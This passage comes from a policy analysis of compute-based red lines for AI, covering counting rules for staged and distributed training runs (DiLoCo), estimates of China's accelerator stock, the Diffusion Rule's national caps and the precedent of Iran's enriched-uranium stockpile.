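The counting rule determines whether a developer can stay under a limit by dividing a model's training into stages. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, saves it, and later trains it with another 6 × 10^25. Each stage is within the limit if counted separately, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and exceed it.

California and New York add the stages of a training run together, so a developer would gain nothing by splitting it. The EU also adds them, though a first stage of 6 × 10^25 operations would exceed its lower threshold by itself. Biden's order referred only to the computing power used to train a model, which left more room for argument about whether to combine the stages. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning.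 But Pistillo and colleagues note that this threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered, so by itself it would not have covered a second stage that built on a first stage of 6 × 10^25.

Synthetic data allows a subtler split. A developer could train one model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then use it to write the training data for a second model, which takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The second model benefits from all 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither run exceeds 10^26. The EU's rule counts the compute used to generate the data. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises but does not answer the question of whether the rule should also count the compute used to train the first model.

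A domestic regulator can in principle request the records that show which model was trained from which. To a foreign state, two stages of training the same model look like separate jobs on the same cluster, perhaps months apart, connected only by a file of saved weights. A rule that adds up the compute from both stages is therefore much better than one that counts them separately, but only for someone who can see the records. The deterring state could instead count everything the cluster does as one run, but then it would really be limiting hardware, and a data centre that trained a hundred small models would exceed the threshold.

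### GPT-5 and the link between size and danger

A limit on run size makes sense as a guard against dangerous capabilities if larger runs produce more capable models, as they did fairly reliably for some years. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how regulators could track companies' use of chips and energy, then roughly estimate the next model's capabilities from scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's performance and the resources used to build it.

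Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less computation to train than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it did better on many useful tasks, such as programming and search. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for all later training. New techniques for training models to reason then made later training far more productive, so a developer could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, a figure Epoch AI calls a rough estimate from limited data. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of later training with the new techniques matches $200 million plus $2 million without them.

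A saving of that size could bring a feared capability under a fixed limit. A capability that had required a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP might now require about 5 × 10^25, half of California's threshold. If a state had set its red line at the size of GPT-4.5's run, a better model would later have been trained without crossing it. Developers can also get more from a finished model with a small amount of later-stage training, or by using more computation on each answer (inference), which no training total includes.

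According to Epoch AI, most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training computation. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, which would put most of those models below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and so below the American threshold of 10^26. The estimate for GPT-4 is very uncertain, however. Very large runs have also disappointed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, without making it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

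Epoch AI considers GPT-5 an exception, caused partly by commercial pressure to release something quickly, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation than GPT-4.5. The episode still favours a trigger based on chips. OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while its flagship run probably got smaller. An observer who tracked only the largest run might have concluded that the company was slowing down, even though its total computing power was growing.

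Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, go further and argue that training computation is a poor guide to military danger. They point to Ukraine's use of AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, running on modest hardware. This is a good argument against relying on a FLOP threshold to control weapons, but a weaker one against a red line for superintelligence, which nobody expects to run on such modest hardware.

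One remedy is to adjust the threshold whenever tests on a broad set of tasks show that a model has reached a given standard with less computation than before. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a system that could halt dangerous training worldwide, suggest this in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A regulator could make such adjustments routinely, but between rivals each reduction would prohibit runs that were previously acceptable, and the best evidence for it would come from models that the other side may refuse to submit for testing.

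A fixed threshold covers more models over time. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. California can respond by processing more reports, but a country that had threatened to sabotage training runs at 10^26 FLOP would have to carry out the threat dozens of times or, more likely, admit that it no longer meant it.

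## One model trained across several data centres

A developer can split a training run into stages to exploit a weak counting rule, or split it across places, with ten sites training one model at the same time. Using several sites doesn't reduce the total under California's law, which counts a model's training compute wherever the chips are. But a rival government usually has to estimate the size of a run from the cluster it can see, and it may not realise that ten clusters are training the same model.

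### Why the chips are usually together

A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide it among a group of chips, and a big run uses many such groups. Each group holds a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of data to calculate a gradient, the direction in which each weight should move to improve the model. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same update. *Agora* (2026), which proposes a way to train over the internet, describes this as a series of global barriers, because no group can start the next step until all have finished exchanging gradients.

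One slow connection therefore holds up every chip. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that the other chips sit idle. Cable length matters even within a building. Microsoft built its Atlanta data centre on two floors partly to shorten the cables between racks, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025).

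Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number. An update to all of them is 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange updates after each one, every step takes 26 seconds, and training takes 2.6 times as long. If they exchange updates every 100 steps, they compute for 1,000 seconds and wait for 16, which adds only 1.6%.

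The table extends the example to slower links. It gives training time as a multiple of what it would be with instant communication.

| Link between sites | Time to send 2 terabytes | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 2.6 | 1.016 | 1.003 |
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes | 321 | 4.2 | 1.64 |
| 60 megabits per second | 3.1 days | about 26,700 | 268 | 54 |

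The last row is a typical home upload speed, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Developers can move up the table by laying better cable or move right by exchanging updates less often. Less frequent exchanges have a drawback that the table doesn't show, because copies of a model that learn from different data diverge between exchanges.

### DiLoCo

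Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed letting the copies drift for a while and then merging them. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the name is short for Distributed Low-Communication. A round of training goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500, without contacting the others.
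3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result, called the outer gradient, is the accumulated change from all 500 steps.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An outer update applies the average to the starting weights, and every site begins the next round from the result.

For M sites, the last three steps are:

average change = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting weights − site's new weights)

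next weights = outer update (starting weights, average change)

If a weight starts at 0.50 and training moves it to 0.60 at one site and 0.56 at another, the changes (old value minus new) are −0.10 and −0.06, which average −0.08. The simplest outer update subtracts this average from 0.50 and gets 0.58, the mean of the two copies. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds, so a weight that has been rising for several rounds is moved up further. This produced much better models than plain averaging, according to a later Google paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

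With eight workers, Douillard and colleagues matched the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Epoch AI, however, drawing on a later study of how the method scales, estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Under a run-size limit, a state that spreads a run across sites would therefore get a weaker model for the same compute. If the factor of 1.5 holds, an eight-site run of 10^27 FLOP yields a model only as good as one from about 6.7 × 10^26 FLOP at a single site.

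Streaming DiLoCo, a later version, sends the model in pieces while training continues and shortens each number in the update to 4 bits. In the example, the shorter numbers would cut the exchange time on a 5-gigabit link from 53 minutes to about 13. A round of 500 steps lasts 83 minutes, so the exchange could finish in the background and add almost nothing to training time.

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program merges updates from whichever sites are ready. Google simulated training on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year on average. When the chips were split into eight groups, they spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue on fewer chips after some failed. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

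### Runs across a company's own campuses

Electricity supply gives companies a practical reason to spread training across data centres. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that supplying five gigawatts in one place in the United States would be hard, and that spreading the load over several counties or states makes it easier.

Google was training across data centres before DiLoCo existed. According to *Gemini* (2023), its network was fast enough to train Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, in several data centres with ordinary step-by-step synchronisation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google did the same for Gemini 2.5, using several groups of 8,960 chips each. According to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026), 93% of the time went into effective training for Gemini 2.5, against 97% for the first Gemini, which was trained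 on a smaller scale. This gap is weak evidence about how much distance slows training, since both models used several data centres and larger fleets lose more time to broken hardware. The data centres for Gemini 2.5 were also close together, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The same article mentions an Nvidia test with a model of 340 billion weights across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

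Microsoft has built data centres to work together over similar distances. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire, and each is designed for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. Microsoft has 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network that joins them to each other and to other sites, and it says they can work on a single training job. It did not name a model trained across both sites or say how much the distance reduces efficiency. The November 2025 announcement may also have partly described plans, since the Wisconsin site officially opened only in June 2026, according to a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

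Google tested DiLoCo at similar distances over much slower links. It trained a model of 12 billion weights on eight groups of chips in four American regions, connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Existing connections between data centres can provide roughly that bandwidth, according to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). Training went about as fast as with all eight groups in one data centre. Conventional synchronisation over the same links was more than ten times slower, though the Google team called this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large conventional run would reserve more bandwidth. In other tests, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for conventional training.

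These models were small. One of the team's longer runs trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). That took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, or about 1/3,000 of California's threshold. Nobody has published a DiLoCo run near frontier scale, though the Google team found that the method compares better with conventional training as models grow.

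A frontier developer with enough fibre may not need DiLoCo. Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, lasting about 100 days, on 23 sites along a 4,800 km network in the eastern United States. The sites would synchronise after each batch, roughly every five seconds. Signals take only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so the main difficulty is bandwidth, because each link would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centres, and synchronisation would lengthen training by at most 5%. Epoch AI still expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can power before they spread a run across distant ones, because distance adds permits, engineering work and points of failure.

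### Runs over the open internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that train over the internet. The communities pool chips that belong to different owners and are connected by far slower links. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) over home connections with ordinary synchronisation would take 5,000 years.

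The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo and about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Participants trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronised for 7 minutes, which lengthened the run by 18%. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as a model trained conventionally with similar compute.

INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 machines to train an existing model of 32 billion weights with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is easier to disperse because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which a machine can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. But Prime Intellect went back to a central cluster for INTELLECT-3, a larger project that also relied on reinforcement learning.

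*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained over the internet, in what its developers call the largest collaborative decentralised pretraining run to date. They compressed the updates more than 146-fold and let anyone contribute, but each contributor ran eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which have far more computing power than a home computer. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a much smaller run, which trained a 2-billion-weight model on 16 separate, fairly modest chips.

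In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that Covenant's network ran at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than a leading data centre. At that speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 35 years. Internet runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown 5-fold a year. If both trends held, internet runs would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mostly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. A government that can commandeer data centres could use the same methods without that problem.

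### Detecting a dispersed run

If a state has to train each model at a single site, a rival government can see where a record run could be taking place, and the site's size limits how fast the run could go. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 145 days on the example cluster. If the state can train across all its sites, its rival has to allow for the whole million accelerators, which could match the model from that run in about 43 days, even with a 1.5-fold penalty for dispersal. Watching only the few biggest sites would also miss most of the chips. Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centres held about 300,000 H100-equivalents each in late 2025, less than 2% of the world total.

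The set of sites can also change during a run. In one of Google's tests, a run with four groups of chips expanded at intervals to as many as 16 groups and finished in 62% of the original time. The groups can use chips of different generations.

Dispersal makes a threat of denial less credible, as well as weakening the warning. A state that means to disrupt a run across eight sites has eight targets instead of one, and with Decoupled DiLoCo, the remaining sites keep training if one drops out. If the example cluster were eight equal sites and one failed permanently on the first day, the run would take about 166 days instead of 145. Google designed the method to cope with hardware faults, but it would give the same protection against sabotage.

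The main counterargument is that a very large run is hard to hide however its owner divides it. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example would each draw between 300 and 800 megawatts, and someone would have to lay thousands of kilometres of fibre between them. Epoch AI thinks governments can track compute fairly easily when it is in a few huge data centres, or in many smaller but still large ones joined by dedicated cables.

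That reassurance depends on the size of the limit. The hardware in Epoch AI's example needs roughly one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so the whole cluster would need only about 200 megawatts, less than the smallest of those 23 sites. It could be split into ten data centres of 20 megawatts each, which could pass for ordinary commercial ones. So a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would be hard to hide by spreading it out, but a run of 10^27 might not be. Lowering the limit to get earlier warning, or to keep up with better algorithms, makes it even easier to hide a run that exceeds it.

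Fibre is a less reliable sign of multi-site training than power is. Microsoft reused some cables it had acquired years earlier, and a DiLoCo run might need no new ones. Visible dedicated links show that a state could train one model across several sites, but not that it is doing so. The Fairwater network, for example, also serves Microsoft's Copilot assistant and other customers' work.

A stock trigger doesn't depend on which sites are working together, because a million accelerators count as a million whether they are in one building or a hundred. DiLoCo is a bigger problem for Abecassis's alternative, a limit on concentration, because small sites that comply with the limit could still train one model together. A stock trigger still requires the observer to find every site. It also misses chips abroad that join a run over the internet, because they belong to no single state's stock, but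 at the speeds reached so far they would add very little to a run of 10^27 FLOP.

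## Counting the accelerators that China controls

An observer who cannot find every data centre can still try to count the chips entering a country. Accelerators come from a few designers, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and pass through factories and ports, so there are records of them in company accounts, customs forms and sometimes indictments. China's chips are hard to count because they arrive by several routes, and some of the chips its companies use are located abroad.

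### Four sources of chips

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written for the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria tried to count China's chips from every source. His figures mostly run to the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
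| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal purchases are the easiest to count because the sellers are public companies. Epoch AI, whose data Zakaria uses, starts with the revenue Nvidia reports for its data-centre division. It estimates each chip model's share of that revenue, mostly from the company's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices to get a number of chips. The total depends heavily on the unit. China bought nearly 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls, but these count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than the H100. Even so, Zakaria thinks the H20 may be better than the H100 at answering users' queries.

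Analysts can estimate China's domestic chip production starting from factory capacity. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, conservatively estimates that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could produce about 45,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month by the end of 2025. If Huawei got all of them, it could have tens of millions of processors a year. But each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China has trouble getting. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. An intelligence service that counted only wafers would therefore greatly overestimate Chinese output. Counting memory instead could miss a hidden supply, though Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's entire domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would reach only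 about 11% of Nvidia's output.

Estimates of smuggling begin with court cases and journalism. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists public allegations covering almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about nine-tenths of them from two cases. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites, according to press reports. Some of these chips may never have reached China.

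Epoch AI's central guess, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, is then that 25% of smuggling is detected, though it allows for anything from 10 to 80%. It combines the resulting total with a separate estimate, based on the number of black-market dealers in China and how much each sells, to get 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's lower figure comes partly from assuming that smugglers brought in fewer of Nvidia's newest chips. News of the Supermicro case alone raised his central estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

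Customs records provide a partial check, since one country's import should be another's export. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Customs records are less useful for estimating totals. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) finds that reported imports and domestic production explain only half of American chip consumption, presumably because many chips arrive inside other products. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through trade and ownership records and believes its total is almost certainly too low.

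### Buildings and workloads

Satellite images can show a data centre's cooling equipment, which indicates how much power its computers draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses this method and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, twice the figure for the hypothetical 23-site American network in the previous section. An observer who wrongly assumed that the site held efficient American chips would have estimated about 170,000 H100-equivalents.

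Site surveys also miss some buildings. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on verified Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Public announcements can instead make the count too high. ChinaTalk has reported on "fake" clusters supposedly containing 10,000 chips.

Nick Corvino started from the work that the chips do, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. His calculation goes as follows:

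1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so those services need about 431,000 of them.
3. Training needs another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at a given moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for their cluster to open. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

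Corvino and Zakaria did not share their numbers until both had finished. Their striking match is still weaker evidence than it looks, because the 20% working share is a judgment based on conversations and commonly proposed ranges. Corvino considers 10 to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million. A share of 31% would instead have matched Zakaria's count without the chips abroad, which is about 1.8 million.

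A reader of Zakaria's article pointed out a speech on a Chinese government website in which an official apparently put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP is 10^15 operations). That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, which is close to Zakaria's count of chips inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic.

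### Why the shares range from 5 to 15%

China's share of world computing power is about 14%, based on its 2.8 million H100-equivalents and the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates the leading designers had sold. The 2.8 million includes about 200,000 from smaller Chinese designers that the 20 million leaves out, but this hardly changes the result. Other estimates are as low as 5%, mostly because they count different things.

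| Estimate | Chips it assigns to China | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese customers bought legally | just over 5% |
| Zakaria, without chips abroad | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips | about 9% |
| Epoch AI's *AI chips* | Chips that ended up in China since 2022, from customs and production data | about 10% |
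| Zakaria, full count | The same as his 9%, plus chips that Chinese companies use abroad | about 14% |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) | Known large clusters | 15% |

The 15% figure is a share of the performance of clusters in one dataset, so it is weak evidence about chips outside those clusters. The other four figures are fairly consistent. By those figures, China legally owns a little over a million H100-equivalents, has perhaps half a million more through smuggling, and uses another million overseas.

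Whether such estimates can support a threat depends on where the limit is. Every count in the table that covers China's whole stock is above the example trigger of 1,000,000, so nobody would have to argue about the evidence. A limit of 3 million would fall within Zakaria's range, and neither government could prove its case from public sources. Still, his range extends by less than a factor of two in either direction, so it is far narrower than Epoch AI's range for the most speculative training runs.

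### What counts as China's

The largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count is chips outside China. American law generally allows Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they are barred from buying. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, those chips add about 37,500 H100-equivalents to the count.

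*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The higher one is all the advanced chips sold, minus those that are not for rent or that American AI developers already use. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure, but the cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers.

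If a stock trigger counts only chips in China, a Chinese developer can stay under it by renting chips abroad. Zakaria doubts that these chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such long distances. But Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build models there and take them home. Methods such as DiLoCo would also let distant sites train a model together over slow links.

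Counting chips by user closes that gap but creates other problems. If a Chinese developer rented American-owned chips in a Malaysian data centre, they would count towards China's total, and a threat against the data centre would be a threat against Malaysia and an American company. The deterring state would also need to know who was renting the chips, and a Chinese developer could rent them under another company's name. When the owner is American, Washington can take the milder step of ordering it to cut off the customer, but this works only if Washington acts before the training run ends.

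Chinese-owned chips overseas differ from rented ones because no provider can cancel the lease. A count by owner should include them, but ownership is easy to disguise. C4ADS describes a network of owners behind Megaspeed who may have ties to China. If those ties are real, an investor in Singapore could hold tens of thousands of chips for Chinese users without any of them appearing in China's official total. Beijing might still lose access to overseas chips in a crisis if the host country seized the building or cut off its electricity.

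Epoch AI's ownership figures cover purchases by Chinese customers, so they would leave out a foreign-owned cluster in Shanghai. Yet Beijing could commandeer that cluster more easily than a Chinese-owned one in Johor. If the limit applied only to Chinese-owned chips, China could get around it by inviting a friendly foreign company to buy the next 100,000 chips and install them near a Chinese laboratory.

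Methods based on electricity or heat can't detect stored chips. A state could keep them in a warehouse until it wanted them, and satellite images would show only the building. Sales records would include legally purchased chips, but not smuggled ones or those made by a Chinese company that kept its output secret. Corvino's figures suggest that much of the stock may be idle even without any attempt at concealment. All the training he counts in a year comes to about 300 million H100-hours, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. A stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents could do that much in under five days.

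A count based on sales records should exclude chips that have worn out. Zakaria does not subtract them, though Epoch AI thinks accelerators typically last three to six years. A state accused of exceeding a limit could claim that its oldest chips no longer work, and only inspectors could check.

### The Diffusion Rule's national caps

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which counted AI chips by country. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close American allies in the first tier had no national cap. Countries in the second tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had national caps. The third tier, which included China, faced the strictest controls.

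Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) says each second-tier country could import advanced chips with a combined "total processing performance" of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000 with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A stock trigger in this unit would avoid the argument over number formats, at least for chips whose speed doubles when the bit length is halved.

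The exemptions were large. Washington could double the cap of any country that adopted similar export controls. Chips below a performance threshold, including the H20, did not count toward the cap, so a country could have imported about 330,000 H20s, with as much arithmetic speed as 50,000 H100s, without using any of its allowance. American cloud companies and others based in the first tier could also get approval to build data centres that did not count toward the caps. SemiAnalysis (2025) thought the rule might restrict Chinese access to rented chips, but saw a big loophole in that part.

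The rule required a number that is much easier to determine than the one a stock trigger would need. It counted imports from a starting date, so nobody had to know how many chips a country already had. Exporters also needed American permission, which gave Washington a record of each approved shipment. Huawei needs no such permission to deliver a chip in Shenzhen, so its deliveries there don't create that record.

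The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before the caps had lasted long enough to test the counting. That month it also announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates. According to Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, the partnership included a plan for 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, ten times what the standard cap had allowed over three years. A government can revise an export limit this way without much danger, but revising a red line would make its next threat harder to believe.

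### From an error in chips to an error in months

An error in the count becomes an error in the date on which a state seems to cross the limit. If the stock grows at a steady rate, the conversion is:

error in months = doubling time in months × log₂(true stock ÷ estimated stock)

If the state has more chips than observers estimate, it crosses the line earlier than they expect. Suppose the stock doubles every year and is really 30% larger than the estimate. The base-2 logarithm of 1.3 is 0.38, so the state crosses the line about 0.38 years, or four and a half months, early.

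The best current growth figure is Epoch AI's finding that the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If stocks grow at the same rate, the 30% error moves the date by 3.4 months. Faster growth shortens this shift because the stock makes up the difference in fewer months. China's stock probably grows more slowly, since Epoch AI found that the share owned by Chinese companies had fallen by the end of 2025, so the table includes longer doubling times.

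| True stock, compared with the estimate | Doubles every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% higher | 3.4 months early | 4.5 months early | 6.8 months early |
| 30% lower | 4.6 months late | 6.2 months late | 9.3 months late |
| 4.8 million, not 2.8 million | 7.0 months early | 9.3 months early | 14.0 months early |
| 1.8 million, not 2.8 million | 5.7 months late | 7.6 months late | 11.5 months late |

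If the limit were 5 million H100-equivalents and China's stock doubled every nine months, Zakaria's central estimate implies that China would cross the limit about seven and a half months after the date of the count. It would cross in about two weeks at the top of his range and in 13 months at the bottom.

A government that wanted to avoid a false accusation would wait until the bottom of the range exceeded 5 million. With the same proportional error, its central estimate would by then be 7.8 million, and the true figure could be as high as 13 million. If it acted on the central estimate instead, it would run a substantial risk of attacking a state that had kept within the limit. A chip register backed by inspections would narrow the range, but China would have to agree to one.

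China's stock may not grow smoothly either. The Council on Foreign Relations considered what would happen if the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those sales would more than double Zakaria's total. The United States would itself have pushed China past the 5 million threshold, so it could hardly threaten sabotage in response.

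### One limit for both countries

Outsiders know the American stock better because most of it belongs to a few companies that report to investors. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Google alone had about 5 million. Even these figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for the chips Google designs itself, which make up most of its total, ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

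An equal limit of 5 million H100-equivalents would let China add more than two million, while the United States would have to shut down or remove about nine million. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, would cross the example trigger of 1,000,000 on its own. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site has 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has almost 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

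A limit of 15 million would not require the United States to dismantle anything, but American companies would reach it within weeks if their stock kept doubling every nine months. China could keep buying for nearly two years at that rate, or for more than three and a half if its stock doubled every 18 months. Beijing would probably like those terms, but Washington would be giving up a growing lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026.

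The United States would give up less under separate limits proportional to current stocks, but China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage of about five to one. Neither government has much reason to agree to the other's preferred version unless it fears an unrestrained race more than it fears falling behind. They would also disagree about rented chips. Each would want the chips that Chinese customers rent in American-owned data centres in Malaysia to count towards the other's total.

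Even if the number were the same for both countries, China could check it more easily than the United States could. Chinese analysts can read Google's and Nvidia's accounts, and American investors would object if those companies stopped publishing them. Zakaria hopes that Chinese chip designers will reveal more about their shipments when they sell shares to the public. But Beijing could tell them to leave those figures out, and it would have a strong reason to do so if the figures might provoke an attack.

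## Iran's enriched uranium as a trigger based on a stockpile

The closest precedent for a threat tied to a national chip stock is the dispute over Iran's enriched uranium. Israel threatened for years to attack if Iran came too close to building a bomb, and observers understood one version of the threat as a limit on how many kilograms of enriched uranium Iran could hold. Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, because in both cases a state acts before the feared system exists rather than waiting to retaliate.

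### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind of atom that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich it, a plant turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spins it in centrifuges, which gradually separate the lighter uranium-235 from the uranium-238. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%.

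On that scale, 20% looks like an early stage, but a much later one when measured by the number of uranium-238 atoms left for each uranium-235 atom.

| Enrichment | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Share of unwanted atoms already removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | about 140 | none |
| 5% | 19 | 86% |
| 20% | 4 | 97% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 99.5% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 99.9% |

The work of enrichment follows a similar pattern to the atoms removed, though not in exact proportion. According to Belfer Center (2013), roughly 90% of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium comes before it reaches 20% enrichment. A state that stockpiles uranium enriched to 20% has therefore already done most of this slow work.

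### The red line of 2012

In *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York* (2012), Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu divided Iran's path to a bomb into low, medium and high enrichment. He wanted a red line drawn before Iran finished medium enrichment, which he expected to happen by the following summer at the latest. After that, he said, Iran would be a few months or possibly a few weeks from having enough uranium for its first bomb.

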